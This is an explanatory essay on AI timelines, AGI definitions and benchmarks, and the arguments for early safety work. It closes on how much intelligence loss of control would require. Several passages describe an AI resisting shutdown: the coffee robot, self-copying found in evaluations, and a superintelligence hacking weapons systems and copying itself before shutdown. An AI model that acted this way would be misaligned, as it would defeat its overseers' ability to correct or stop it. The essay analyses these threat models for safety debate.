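This standard is harder than human-level in one respect, because the AI has to equal an architect at architecture and a sound engineer at sound, and no single person could do that across all 240 projects. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish human-level AI from "economy-level" AI, which would have to match the combined skills of a whole workforce. The standard is easier in other respects, because Mazeika's team left out physical work, projects that need conversation with the client and jobs done in a team. An agent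 could therefore score 100 per cent and still be worse than people at managing a project or tutoring a child. AGI has not arrived by OpenAI's own definition, since the best agent fails on most of these projects, and they are only a sample of the work that someone can do alone at a computer.

### Learning something new

ARC Prize tries to measure how well a system handles tasks it could not have prepared for. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced its latest test in March, describes a set of small game-like environments that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and reach it. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions that successful players needed on each level. An AI scores well if it needs few actions compared with this baseline, since a system that finds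 the answer by chance after thousands of attempts has not learned much.

People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, but the leading models scored below 1 per cent when the test appeared. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it has written from one move to the next. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning and uses OpenAI's own method of compressing a long history. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels in the adapted setup.

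The standard score is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a real AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But people playing the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so it seems fairer to let a machine remember too when judging how close AI is to human ability.

The newest models have raised both figures. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent. It does not label the setups, but standard scores are lower. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports 79 per cent for Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and quotes 70.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

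ARC Prize does not regard any of this as proof of AGI. Its games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Not all good models do well on the games, either. One version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles, but 5.81 per cent on the games.

### Why the same model looks brilliant and poor

GPT-6 Astra is an example of jagged capabilities. It beats the typical human player at learning strange games, and it scored 98 per cent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. But it failed on about four-fifths of the freelance projects. Live Science reported that, in independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, it also did worse than OpenAI's previous model at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

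Part of the reason is the way companies train models. Hendrycks and colleagues found GPT-5 strongest in areas with a vast amount of text to learn from, such as general knowledge and mathematics. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, adds that software can check a mathematical proof or a piece of code, so a company can generate unlimited practice problems with answers known to be right, but nobody can do this for military strategy. He accuses people who take Astra's mathematical ability as evidence of AGI of the fallacy of composition, because they assume that a system excellent at one kind of thinking must be excellent at every kind.

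The warning about the fallacy is sound, but the freelance results fit poorly with the explanation. It is hard to check automatically whether a client would like an animation or a floor plan, so Mazeika and colleagues had to pay people to do all the judging. If progress depended on automatic checking, it should have been slow on this work, but the best score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year. Either companies have found other ways to train for such work, or skills from easily checked subjects carry over more than Marcus expects.

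AI's uneven abilities also make "human-level" a strange milestone to wait for. If the term means matching people at everything, AI won't qualify until its weakest ability reaches human level. By then, its strongest abilities will probably have been superhuman for years. Its chess already is, and some of its mathematics may be.

### Has it already arrived?

In a 2026 *Nature* comment, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who between them work on philosophy, machine learning and language, argued that current language models already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. They pointed out that we consider people generally intelligent without requiring them to be perfect or to master every subject. This is a fair reply to critics who treat each silly mistake as a disproof. It has less force against the objection that models can't form new lasting memories,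 because an adult with that limitation would have a severe disability.

Legg's position lies between theirs and the doubters'. He separates "minimal" AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, from "full" AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he would accept that minimal AGI had arrived if a system passed a broad set of ordinary human tasks and teams with full access to it then searched for months without finding a weak point. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028. By 25 November he provisionally gave a 65 per cent chance of it arriving before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal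 AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

Hassabis has a much more demanding definition. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, he said that AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including those that let Einstein arrive at general relativity and Mozart write as he did, as well as physical skill. He thought this was five to ten years away. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) endorsed both the definition and the caution, and predicted that there would be no AGI this decade. But in October Hassabis told an interviewer that AGI was two to three years away, saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

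Marcus may still be right, since someone else's change of mind is weak evidence. His standard for AGI does seem to vary, though. He also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and that adult would not have to rival Einstein or Mozart. A person could consistently believe that AI will match a well-educated adult by 2029 but not Einstein until 2045, and could then report either date as the arrival of AGI.

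All of these people have something at stake. Legg and Hassabis work for a company that sells AI, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising such companies. Forecasters' track records are therefore worth checking.

### The record of past forecasts

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The largest errors came from the public and from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed that figure by July. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of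 the year, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

ARC Prize made a similar mistake. Before it released its games, its staff expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even once AI could finish the games, but this turned out to be wrong after about half a year.

This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of slow progress. It is a weaker reason to believe that AGI is near, because Todd scored forecasts of things like test results and revenue, and AI has often done well on a test long before it could do the corresponding job. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks's test when it could complete fewer than one in fifty freelance projects. The record also covers only eighteen months, and a forecaster who was too cautious during rapid growth could easily overcorrect.

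### Would the arrival of AGI change anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the debate about when AGI will arrive is misplaced. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The first nuclear test was unmistakable and had immediate consequences for every government, and they expect neither to be true of AGI. People disagree so much about the definition of AGI that they won't agree on when it has arrived. Some commentators had already applied the term to o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and little happened as a result.

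Narayanan and Kapoor argue on economic grounds that an invention changes a society only when organisations adopt it, which means redesigning jobs, retraining staff and settling who is liable for mistakes. This took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. The Algorithmic Bridge made the same point about Astra, quoting the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that "the human bottlenecks are slow". Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power over the world, so they reject the idea that a system automatically becomes dangerous once it is capable enough. They have developed these arguments into a wider view of AI as a "normal technology".

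The argument about adoption works well for hospitals and tax offices, but much less well for people who don't need anyone's permission to use a new model. Criminals can use one on the day it comes out, and AI companies can immediately use their own models for research. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Recursive AI" for a system that could do all of AI research without people and so produce much more advanced successors. If such a system is possible, it could have large effects within months of its arrival. But this is a different threshold from AGI, so the example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AGI is the wrong thing to watch for, but casts doubt on their expectation of slow change.

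If they are right about AGI, neither side can rely on the familiar argument that disaster is close once AGI is announced, or that people are safe until then.

### What is left of the premise

Whether human-level AI is far off depends partly on how it is defined. If AGI has to equal Einstein, Mozart and a professional athlete, it may well be more than ten years away. But dismissing AI safety on these grounds also requires the claim that only human-level AI can cause a catastrophe, and "human-level" has to mean the same thing in both claims. With a standard this high, the claim about catastrophe is very hard to believe, since an AI would hardly need Mozart's musical ability to help somebody make a weapon or to escape its developers' control. A lower standard, such as Legg's minimal AGI, makes that claim more plausible but weakens the claim that human-level AI is far off, because a well-informed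 forecaster puts the chance of reaching that standard before 2028 at roughly two in three. A sceptic could reasonably halve that figure, but a one-in-three chance is still too high to dismiss as remote.

People who worry about AI would still be unwise to base their case on an early date for AGI. Legg's estimate leaves a 35 per cent chance that even minimal AGI will not arrive before 2028. If it doesn't, anyone who had argued that AI was dangerous because AGI was imminent would have lost their argument, even if the models of 2028 were dangerous. *A Definition of AGI* lists kinds of AI that might come before or after AGI, including one that could engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that could attack power grids and financial systems. Warnings about those systems must be based on evidence about biology and computer security, which a forecast of AGI can neither provide nor refute.

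## Whether a danger that may be decades away calls for work now

People might need to start work on AI safety now, even if the sceptics are right that human-level AI is several decades away and even if nothing less capable could cause a catastrophe, because some problems take decades to solve. AI researchers argued about this in public in the second half of the 2010s, mostly by analogy, and people still use the same analogies.

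### From Mars to an asteroid

The most famous argument against working on such a danger now is Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, added in the HuffPost article *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity* that nobody had even landed on the planet yet. In a longer quotation in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), he said that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but that this was so far away that he did not know "how to productively work on that".

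Ng had three complaints, any of which could be true without the others. He thought the danger was remote, he could not see what anyone could usefully do about it, and he believed fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on an imaginary problem when job losses were a real one.

Ng's reason for thinking the danger remote looks weaker now. At the time, almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, where a system learns from examples labelled by people, and labelled examples were scarce. He was excited about methods that need no labels, but said nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come. Companies have since trained language models on vast amounts of unlabelled text. Ng was right to hedge his guess of hundreds of years with "I don't know".

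In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to replace the analogies with data. He asked 193 fellows of the main American association for AI research when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies:

| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0% |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years from now | 67.5% |
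| Never | 25% |

Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon. According to the headline of his article in MIT Technology Review, experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out in their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), that the survey had not asked about threats. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni was in effect counting him among the unworried. Etzioni's main target was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the danger famous. But Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near or that anyone could predict its date with precision. He even thought that the experts he had surveyed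 gave too little weight to late dates.

Etzioni's question was also weak because it allowed only one answer. A researcher who saw a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would probably have ticked the same box as one who saw no chance before 2500.

Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. This works against the idea that 25 years is too far off to matter, but nobody can measure the approach of superintelligence the way scientists can measure warming as it happens. Greenhouse gases also build up in the air, so scientists know roughly how much each year of delay adds to the problem.

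They also told the story of Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, who on 11 September 1933 called the prospect of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction that made it possible. The story is a good warning against trusting an expert who says something will never happen, but it is hand-picked, because people rarely tell stories about experts who dismissed a technology that then failed to appear.

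In a brief reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, welcomed the agreement that claims about risk need data, and said "time will tell" about the remaining differences.

In his 2019 IEEE Spectrum reply to Ng, Russell wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also objected that Ng's comparison relied on the absurdity of moving billions of people to Mars. Nobody was trying to do that, he argued, but companies and governments were already putting huge resources into more capable AI. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there.

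Ng's analogy shows that people can start work on a problem too early, because a city planner in 2015 could have done nothing useful about crowding on Mars. But crowding builds up slowly and visibly, and the residents could respond as it happened, which may not be true of a dangerous AI. The asteroid analogy shows that the time to start depends on how long the work will take. However, it makes the case for starting now look stronger than it is, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, whereas the date of superintelligence and the danger from it are both in dispute. AI systems in 2069 may also have little in common with present ones, while an asteroid will be much the same object then as it is today.

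The comparison to a Mars colony without air is apt in that the danger comes from something people are choosing to build. But everyone knows that people need air, and no space agency would launch a crew without it. If unsafe AI were as obviously useless to its makers as an airless colony is to a space agency, they would solve the problem for their own reasons.

The meaning of "far off" has changed since this exchange. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord relays an observation by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years and argued for starting work at once because preparation might take that long. Now many people known for their *long* timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

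### The timing argument

Russell's principle was that the right time to worry about a problem depends both on when it will occur and on how long people will need to prepare and carry out a solution. It can be put more exactly. Let *A* be the number of years until dangerous AI arrives, *S* the number of years until work on a solution starts, and *D* the number of years the work takes. The work comes too late if

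*A* < *S* + *D*.

Nobody knows *A*, so the useful quantity is the probability that AI arrives in fewer than *S* + *D* years. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 25 per cent chance of dangerous AI within 20 years and a 45 per cent chance within 35. The median arrival date, by which there is a 50 per cent chance that it has arrived, is then more than 35 years away.

| Plan | Work takes | Work ends in | Chance that AI comes first |
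|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 20 years | Year 20 | 25% |
| Wait 15 years | 20 years | Year 35 | 45% |
| Wait 15 years, then work faster | 5 years | Year 20 | 25% |

Suppose someone thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of dangerous AI within 20 years and a 45 per cent chance within 35, so it is probably more than 35 years away. If the solution takes 20 years whenever people start, waiting 15 years raises the chance of being too late from 25 to 45 per cent. But if better tools and knowledge reduce the work to 5 years by then, people can wait and still finish on the same date, with no greater chance of being too late.

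Anyone who argues for waiting must show that the delay will shorten the work by at least as much time as it uses up. A median forecast that puts human-level AI decades away is not enough to show this. Some work probably does speed up this much, such as experiments that are hard to design before the relevant systems exist. Work that depends on people and institutions seems less likely to, because training a generation of researchers or negotiating a treaty takes years whatever tools are available. The argument for waiting also assumes that somebody will actually start when the delay ends, although the danger may look no closer then than it does today.

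The length of the work is also uncertain, which is why Russell thought an asteroid would set off an emergency project immediately. If the solution in the example were equally likely to take 20 or 35 years, work started now would finish too late in 35 per cent of cases.

The figures assume that unfinished work is worthless. If AI arrived in year 14, a team that had started at once would count as no better off than one that had not begun, which makes waiting look better than it is. But the figures also leave out the cost of 15 extra years of work, which makes starting now look better than it is. And 25 per cent is the chance that AI arrives before the work is finished, not the chance of catastrophe, since the AI might be safe without the work or dangerous despite it.

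### Can work this early be useful?

Ng's doubt that work now can be productive is a stronger objection than his doubt about dates. Ord, who takes existential risk very seriously, gives one of the best defences of this objection in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, first posted in 2014. He calls the basic difficulty "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how to deal with it. He imagines a woman who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might then find that another part of AI was the real problem, that regulation was more important than research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

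But he did not conclude that people should wait, because other kinds of work are worth more the earlier someone does them:

- Course setting means finding out whether current efforts are going in the right direction. A mistake costs less if people correct it sooner.
- Self-improvement, such as training or a better-run organisation, leaves more years in which to use the new abilities.
- Growth brings in more money and more people, who may bring in others. Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred extra hours of work later.

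Ord also considered "serial depth", the need to finish one stage of a job before starting the next, as builders must finish one storey before they start on the one above. Hiring more people at the end cannot speed up research that has to go through many such stages. Ord was least sure of this point, because the business examples he knew of suggested delays of only a couple of years. The timing argument relies heavily on it, since a solution that needs 20 years however much anyone spends must have a great deal of serial depth.

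Experience since 2014 fits Ord's advice quite well. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist when he wrote, so nobody could have tested a safety method on one. But around the time of the reply to Etzioni, Ord met Dafoe, who was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord did not understand what Dafoe meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field, and governments compete for their advice. Dafoe could do this useful work without knowing what AI would look like in 2026, though one success does not show that founding fields usually works.

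Ord later added a reason to do some specific research early. His colleague Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that if AI comes early, only people already working on safety can help, whereas if it comes late, many others will have had time to contribute. An extra year of research therefore makes more difference if AI comes early. He assumed that, when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. On that assumption, an extra researcher adds ten times as much to the chance of success in a field a tenth of the size.

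This can offset a low probability. Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with AI arriving in the five decades after that ("later"), and asked researchers at his institute for estimates. Their median answers made AI soon only 0.22 times as likely as AI later, but made current work 1.5 times as relevant to it, and expected only a tenth as much total work on it. The value of extra work on the soon case, relative to the later one, was therefore

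0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3.

So work on the less likely, early case was worth about three times as much. In a second version of the model, where research today attracts more research in future, work on the later case was worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt got only five estimates for most of the quantities, and they varied widely. One person estimated that total work differed by a factor of only 1.4, which lowers the first result from 3.3 to about 0.5. He concluded that neither kind of work is hugely better than the other, and that people were probably neglecting the early case.

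Ng's objection was thus partly right about detailed technical work in 2015. It is much weaker now, when most technical AI safety research consists of experiments on existing models. A sceptic can still doubt that the results will apply to a very different system in 2060, but can hardly say there is nothing to work on.

### Whether the money could do more good elsewhere

Even useful safety work takes money that could be spent on something else. Ng preferred to prepare for job losses, and somebody else might prefer to buy malaria nets, which save lives today. The timing argument is a reason to think that work which starts in 15 years may be too late, but it doesn't show that the work is worth more than the nets.

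Some people reply that existential risk is so high, and the future at stake so vast, that reducing the risk must come before everything else. The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of risk tend to weaken this reasoning, because they imply a shorter future and so make it less valuable to reduce the risk now. In a simplified calculation where humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century, it can expect to survive only about four more. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk then adds 0.05 centuries on average, because another disaster will probably come soon. If the risk is only 1 per cent a century, the same reduction adds a whole century.

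The result changes if the danger is high now but will fall sharply once people learn to manage it, because surviving this century would then lead to a long and safe future. The result also doesn't affect the ordinary case for prevention. A catastrophe that killed most people now alive would be terrible even if humanity had only four centuries left, and governments spend money on much smaller risks. Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk is *overwhelmingly* important, so a government could accept his argument and still pay for some AI safety research.

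A funder who is unsure can also invest the money and spend it later. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* treats this as a calculation with six inputs: the starting capital, the return on investment, and the median and spread of both the date of AGI and the research spending needed to make it safe. As in the timing argument, the answer depends on when AGI will come and how much work it will take to make it safe, and nobody knows either.

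Saving money for later safety work also carries risks. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that funders should probably spend more now, and it names the FTX Foundation as one of the organisations with a crucial role in funding such work. The cryptocurrency exchange behind that foundation collapsed in November 2022, and the money it had promised for later years disappeared.

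### Waiting for a warning

Perhaps nobody needs to decide any of this yet, because people will have later chances to step in. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker gave the shortest version of this argument. If someone imagines an all-powerful doomsday computer, he wrote, the way to deal with the threat is "don't build one". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs a longer version from several writers. Before a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, people would have to make a series of choices, and could choose differently at each:

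- whether to build it at all;
- whether to give up control of the resources it needs, such as energy and computer chips;
- whether to automate the whole economy, so that it no longer depends on human workers;
- whether to let it control weapons of mass destruction;
- whether to turn it off once it becomes a threat.

Swoboda and colleagues think that all but the first of these come too late. A superintelligence is by definition much better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems instead of asking for access, and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to switch it off. This follows almost directly from the definition, so we can infer little from it about systems that are dangerous but well short of superintelligent.

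They think choosing not to build is more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system before they finish it, and to stop everyone from building it. Both are difficult. Developers have been surprised by what their own models can do, and no leading lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. The failed pause is fairly weak evidence that stopping everyone is difficult, because the letter's signatories had no disaster to point to. Companies and governments might act very differently after an AI system had killed several thousand people.

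A warning helps only if enough time remains to act on it. If it comes five years before the danger and the solution takes twenty, the solution will be fifteen years late even if work starts immediately. Stopping AI development would be quicker than solving the problem, but it would require laws that let a government halt a project, inspectors who can tell whether a company has complied, and some way for rival countries to check on each other. All of these take years to set up, so anyone who relies on later checkpoints has a reason to want this work done early.

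The warning may not be clear either. Ord expects the uncertainty about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation, to last until it is almost here, when only crude responses will be possible. He compares a minister who picks the most convenient forecast with the mayor of a town beside a volcano. If experts put the chance of an eruption next year at 20 per cent, they think it credible that nothing will happen, but the mayor can't plan as if they had ruled an eruption out. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview from July, includes treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual in its list of common mistakes.

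### What timelines do change

The expected date of human-level AI affects which safety work to do, but doesn't settle whether to do any. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks people should plan for the whole range, and put somewhat more effort into early scenarios than their probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared for those.

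If powerful AI comes within a few years, it will probably be a more capable version of present models, and developers will need safety methods that are almost ready to use. This favours research on the systems that exist today. If powerful AI comes in 2045, the leading companies, the technology and the political situation may all be different, and a method designed around the details of a 2026 chatbot may be useless. In that case, it is better to do more general research and to build skills and institutions that people can adapt.

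Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its authors call rough, compares futures in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to school and university students is worth much less in the 2027 case, because few of them would finish their training in time. Supporting politicians in junior offices helps only if they have time to rise to senior ones, and building a community of AI safety researchers in China would probably take a long time too. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable if little time remains.

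The answer also depends on what a person can contribute. According to Forethought, experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on the case where AI arrives early. Funders may do more good by preparing for the middle case, since new projects could not use tens of billions of dollars well within a year or two.

Slow projects remain worthwhile even for people who think that AI may come quickly. Ord considered writing another book, which would take about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book would keep about 80 per cent of the expected value it would have if there were no risk of being too late. For someone who put the chance at 60 per cent, the book would keep only 40 per cent. That person might well choose something quicker, but would not need to limit themselves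 to projects that pay off by next year.

People who prepare for AI to arrive early also risk their credibility. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that if their work became too prominent and AI did not arrive when expected, they would look silly and might find it harder to get attention for the more likely case that AI arrives late. They can reduce this risk by giving a probability along with the date.

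### How much of the dispute is about dates

If different timelines were the main cause of disagreement about AI risk, people who agreed about timelines should roughly agree about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute studied this in its project "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, summarises the project. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were specialists, and the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

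Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which the organisers defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants who agreed about when powerful AI would arrive still disagreed about the danger.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
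| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start of the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics thought powerful AI very slightly more likely to arrive this century than the worried group did, although a common reading of the dispute is that sceptics doubt it will. The two groups disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The sceptics expected AI to take centuries to displace humans. They doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that led to extinction, that killing everyone would be easy even for an advanced AI, and that society would respond badly to the danger. They also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, whereas the worried group thought of the large animals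 that died out after humans arrived.

Timelines still explain part of the gap. If one person expects powerful AI in 2035 and another in 2090, both can be nearly certain of it by 2100, so the 90 and 88 per cent figures would not show the difference. The groups also differ by about 400 years on when AI will displace humans, though that is a much later stage than human-level AI. When the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms, the groups came close to agreeing.

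More evidence about the next few years might not help much. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would on average close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The sample was small and far from random. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study and funds work on AI risk, helped to choose the worried participants. The forecasts are also more than three years old. Still, the participants hardly changed their views, even though they were well informed and could summarise each other's arguments accurately.

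Several of the sceptics took the risk seriously. One wrote that a 1 per cent risk is a high risk, and another thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. The sceptics' median was lower, at 0.12 per cent, but that is still about a one in 800 chance of civilisation ending for good.

People with very different timelines can also agree on what to do. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the writers behind two widely read works. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon produce superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology* sets out Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Three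 *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for it of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it any time soon, and think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

Despite this, the two groups agreed on eleven points. They accept that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world would not be normal at all if strong AGI arrived within ten years. Neither group thinks anyone has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values and expectations, and both want more research on it. They think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let current ones control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to notice if a company is secretly using AI to rapidly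 improve AI.

They also agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests, including the ARC-AGI games. Because both groups had allowed for high scores on those games, the newest models' results are only weak evidence of who is right about the longer term.

The agreement is easiest to explain for measures that are useful on any timeline and cost fairly little. An outside audit can find a security flaw in a 2026 model whether strong AGI comes in 2030 or 2080. The eleven points don't include a halt to AI development, which would mean giving up real benefits for as long as it lasted. The case for a halt depends far more on when strong AGI comes, and on whether controls other than alignment can help people manage advanced AI, which the two groups still disagree about. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these controls to help, while *AI 2027* predicts that they will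 fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

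## How much intelligence loss of control requires

The best-known arguments that AI could escape human control require a machine that has a goal that conflicts with what people want, recognises that power would help it reach that goal, and can gain and keep that power. Most of these arguments are about superintelligence, which encourages the view that loss of control requires a human-level machine. Of all AI catastrophes, this one seems most clearly to need such a machine, because a machine that escapes its makers and then prevents them from stopping it presumably has to outwit them, whereas people can misuse a program that understands nothing. Even Transformer grants that the risk of losing control depends on AGI.

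### Why a machine might seek power

The orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in 2012, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The standard example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Being extremely good at physics, planning and persuasion would not by itself make the machine agree with people who find this goal idiotic.

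The orthogonality thesis is a reply to people who expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to be kind. It doesn't show that machines will probably have bad goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often use the thesis as if it did, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. This criticism is fair, because the likelihood of bad goals depends on how companies train their systems and can't be worked out from a claim about all possible minds.

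The other main idea is instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, and some instrumental goals help with almost any other. Whatever a machine's final goal is, it can usually achieve more of it by staying in operation, improving its abilities and acquiring more resources. Sufficiently intelligent agents will therefore tend to pursue these things even if nobody designed them to. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

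This reasoning does not take much intelligence. The coffee robot has to know that it has an off switch, that somebody might use it, and that it could not then deliver the coffee. But a robot that knew only this could not stop someone from unplugging it. Instrumental convergence explains why a fairly limited machine might have a motive to resist people, but not what it would need to succeed.

### General and instrumental intelligence

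The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, charge that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses. They set it out like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

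Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns *general* intelligence, the kind humans have but to a greater degree. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. On that reading, the conclusion does not follow.

They then try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for moral reasons, so a machine that greatly exceeds people in every respect should be able to do this too.

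If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the danger becomes doubtful. DeepMind's AlphaGo is superhuman at winning at Go, and it threatens nobody, because it considers only the board. Müller and Cannon call this bounded view of a problem a "frame". A Go program could become dangerous only by stepping outside its frame and realising that its electricity supply, or the human race, affects its chances of winning. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that can widen its frame as the general does seems to have general intelligence. It would then be arbitrary to suppose that the machine can work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, but can't work out that some things matter more than winning.

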